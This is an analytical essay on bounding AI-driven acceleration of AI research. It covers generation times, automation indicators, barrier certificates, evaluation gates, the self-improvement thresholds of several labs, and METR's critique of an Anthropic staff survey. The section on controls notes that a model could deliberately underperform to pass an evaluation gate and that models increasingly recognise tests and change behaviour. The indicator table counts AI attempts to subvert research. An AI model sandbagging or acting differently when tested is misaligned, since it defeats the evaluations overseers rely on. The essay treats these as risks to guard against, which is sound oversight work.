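The count of rounds has to include any already under way when the period starts. Over 14 months, four three-month rounds fit if the first starts on day one, but five can finish if one was about to end, which raises the limit on capability growth from 16-fold to 32-fold. Gains from separate loops can also multiply. If better pretraining and better agent software each double capability every three months, the yearly limit is 256-fold.

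| Assumption | How to check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No round takes less than three months | Compare reported start and finish dates with the logs of training jobs | AI takes over the slow steps |
| No round more than doubles capability | Test each model and its predecessor on the same tasks | A new training method gives a larger jump |
| No other loop adds to the gains | List every change to training, agent software and hardware | Small software changes accumulate between models |
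| Nothing comes from outside | Review purchases, partnerships and new hires | A rival publishes a better method |
| The starting level is right | Test unreleased models too | The best model is already twice as good as the one on record |

"Doubling" also has to be measured on a particular scale. If the laboratory chose software efficiency, the 16-fold limit would already be too low for Anthropic. At 4.5 index points per doubling, the company's recent trend of 29 points a year equals about 87-fold annual growth, which would pass 16-fold in seven or eight months.

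### Generation times and other indicators

Laboratories could help check the first assumption by reporting their generation times, as Ord proposes. A useful report would include the dates when work on a model began and when that model first helped to build its successor. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company that releases a model every two months may be running several nine-month projects at once, and it may use its best model only internally.

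Reported times describe past rounds, so the laboratory also has to show which steps can't go faster. Suppose a 90-day round consists of 60 days of coding and experiments followed by a 30-day training run. If AI cut the time for coding and experiments to almost nothing, 12 rounds would fit into a year, and the limit would rise from 16-fold to 4,096-fold. A training algorithm that needed half as much computation could shorten the training run too.

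*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has automated AI research and of the effects of that automation. Several are relevant to whether generation time is about to fall or the gain per round is about to rise, though generation time is not itself one of the indicators.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
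| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed test score | How large software gains are | Models may already have mastered the test |
| Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | The answer depends on the task and on the people |
| How researchers spend their time | Which steps still wait for people | Hours don't show which step holds up the rest |
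| How the company divides its computing | Whether more of it goes to running AI inside the company | Staff may label the same job differently |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | The share also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Which human checks remain | Staff may approve everything without looking |
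| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the other records are trustworthy | The count includes only detected attempts |

Computing's share of spending can easily mislead. If a company spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on computing, computing's share is 67%. If the company then doubles its computing budget, the share rises to 80%, even if AI does none of the research.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the indicators together. For example, they would worry if a company used AI in more high-stakes decisions while the defect rate in AI-generated research rose. That combination suggests a growing "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. This gap is distinct from speed and can grow even while capability stays within its limit.

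### Enforcing a limit

A laboratory can infer from its records that rounds will take three months, or it can enforce that limit by refusing to start a new round until three months after the last one began. If it enforces the limit, it has to make sure that nobody breaks the rule, but it no longer has to forecast how fast AI could work. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes speed limits on monthly capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels.

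Engineers have a standard tool for proving that a controlled system stays within a limit, called a barrier certificate. They choose a boundary and prove that the controls always slow the system enough before it gets there. For a capability limit B, one sufficient condition is

dI/dt ≤ k × (B − I)

where k is a positive constant. With B = 100 and k = 0.5 per year, capability may rise by at most 25 a year when it is at 50, by 5 a year at 90 and by 0.5 a year at 99. Starting from 50, it can be no higher than 70 after one year and 96 after five, and it never passes 100.

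The proof applies to the engineers' model of the system. Suppose capability is 90 and the controller has set the power so that, according to the model, capability rises by 5 a year. If a better algorithm has made the actual rate 60 a year, capability passes 100 in two months. A laboratory that tests capability every three months would find out too late.

When capability improves in rounds, a rule for stopping work has to look one round ahead. If a round can at most double capability, the laboratory has to stop once capability is above 50 to be sure of staying at or below 100. If a round could multiply capability by as much as eight, the laboratory would have to stop once capability is above 12.5. A rule that stops work only after a model has scored above 100 limits the number of such models but doesn't prevent the first one.

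Jafari and colleagues say in their conclusion that they constructed barrier certificates, but they omit the designs "for brevity". Their main theorem on control assumes that some permitted policy already keeps dI/dt below a function a(I) that meets the Osgood condition, and concludes that capability doesn't blow up. Finding and enforcing that policy is the hard part. If an operator could do both, the same inequality would also bound capability over a limited period. With a(I) = I, for example, capability could grow at most 2.72-fold in a year.

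The paper's list of controls includes power caps, limits on computing jobs and incoming data, and evaluation gates, which hold a model back until it has gone through certain tests.

| Control | What it limits directly | What a limit on capability also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Power cap | Electricity used at a site | A maximum capability gain per joule, and no work at other sites |
| Throttle | Computing jobs or operations per second | A maximum gain per operation, and a scheduler that nobody can bypass |
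| Evaluation gate | Whether a model goes on to the next stage | Tests that reveal its full ability, and a maximum gain per round |

A power cap is the easiest of these to enforce, and a gate tests capability most directly. But a gate works only if the model performs as well as it can, because a model that deliberately did badly could pass. Chan and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour.

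### What companies count as acceleration

Leading companies have set thresholds for AI-driven acceleration, and the most detailed is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect in July, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes *or expects* AI capabilities to advance at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. That rate must be twice what the company would otherwise expect and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration.

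Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. If computing and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, together they give a 9-fold gain a year, and the doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count by itself, because research may speed up by less. Anthropic (2026) added this clarification in April, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean doubling either progress or productivity.

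OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also tracks self-improvement. Its April 2025 version defines the "critical" level as either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second condition is close to a threshold on generation time. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a level at which AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024.

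These multiples are further apart than they look because progress compounds. If normal progress is 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, progress at five times that pace is about 59,000-fold a year.

Crossing any of the three thresholds calls for stronger safeguards, but none of them is a bound on capability by a given date. At its critical level, OpenAI is also supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard. Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't automatically stop research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop training at a certain capability level unless it could be sure of safety. It now plans measures such as better security, comprehensive logs of AI development and published risk reports, and says it remains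 free to pause.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* summarises a securities filing in which Anthropic said that it might soon reach the threshold, that it had identified no current model as exceeding it, and that it had not always recognised past accelerations immediately. On 10 November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold. The words "or expects" mattered here, because the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

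Basing a safety trigger on an expectation makes sense because safeguards take time to build and confirmation of a doubling may come too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they could check a measurement. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled makes this expectation more credible, though METR also relied on private data.

A company can also require proof that a model is safe. When OpenAI tested a model's hacking ability, it announced that it could not rule out the critical level for cyberattacks. It did not wait for proof that the model had reached that level. The elasticity test of Jafari and colleagues instead requires proof of acceleration.

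### A survey that could not rule much out

In February 2026 Anthropic claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. This was a claim about existing models, so it should have been easier to support than a forecast. But most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the models, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

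METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) explains why the survey was weak evidence. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would therefore have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%.

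Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also objected that staff were told in the survey's opening line that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and that a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR already doubted, because of its own experiments, that people can judge how much AI helps them.

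Anthropic also treated the absence of *full* automation as enough to show that the risk was low, a gap in the argument that a better survey would not have closed. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. In the example above, people would still be part of every round, but a round might take a month instead of three.

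METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report: its own tests of the model, and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report. It recommended an answer such as "below 1%", more participants, neutral wording, and figures on algorithmic efficiency and research spending over time, which would also help to support a bound on growth.

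### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some limits on their own, but those limits are loose. Estimates for Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, imply that it could carry out at most about 2.3 × 10^28 eight-bit operations in three months. A three-month training run confined to that site can't exceed this, whatever its owner reports. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations each, so the limit allows a run more than 200 times as large. It also doesn't show how much better the algorithms might get.

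The tighter bounds depend on generation times, unreleased models and the division of computing between projects, all of which companies keep private. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside reviewers help, though the company controls much of what they see. For the May review, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, has also had to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

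OpenAI's threshold received less outside scrutiny. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the safety document for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. The post calls for independent bodies to decide when a company has crossed a threshold.

It is also hard to know which way a company's own figures might be biased. A company has a reason to report slow progress if it wants to avoid costly safeguards, and fast progress if it is selling shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow down alone.

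Confidential reporting could overcome some of the secrecy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures such as how companies divide their computing and what share of their spending goes to it, possibly publishing only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets, but industry averages can't bound the speed of the fastest company. If four companies need six months per round and a fifth needs one month, the average is five months. The regulator would have to know the shortest time and check it against that company's logs.

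Claims with a date build up a record. A laboratory could give an auditor a sealed limit every three months, and the auditor could later compare it with the best internal model. But even if the trials were independent and equally likely to fail, 20 correct limits in a row would take five years and, at 95% confidence, would rule out only a failure rate above 14%. If AI took over more of the research during those years, the early successes would be weak evidence that the next limit would hold.
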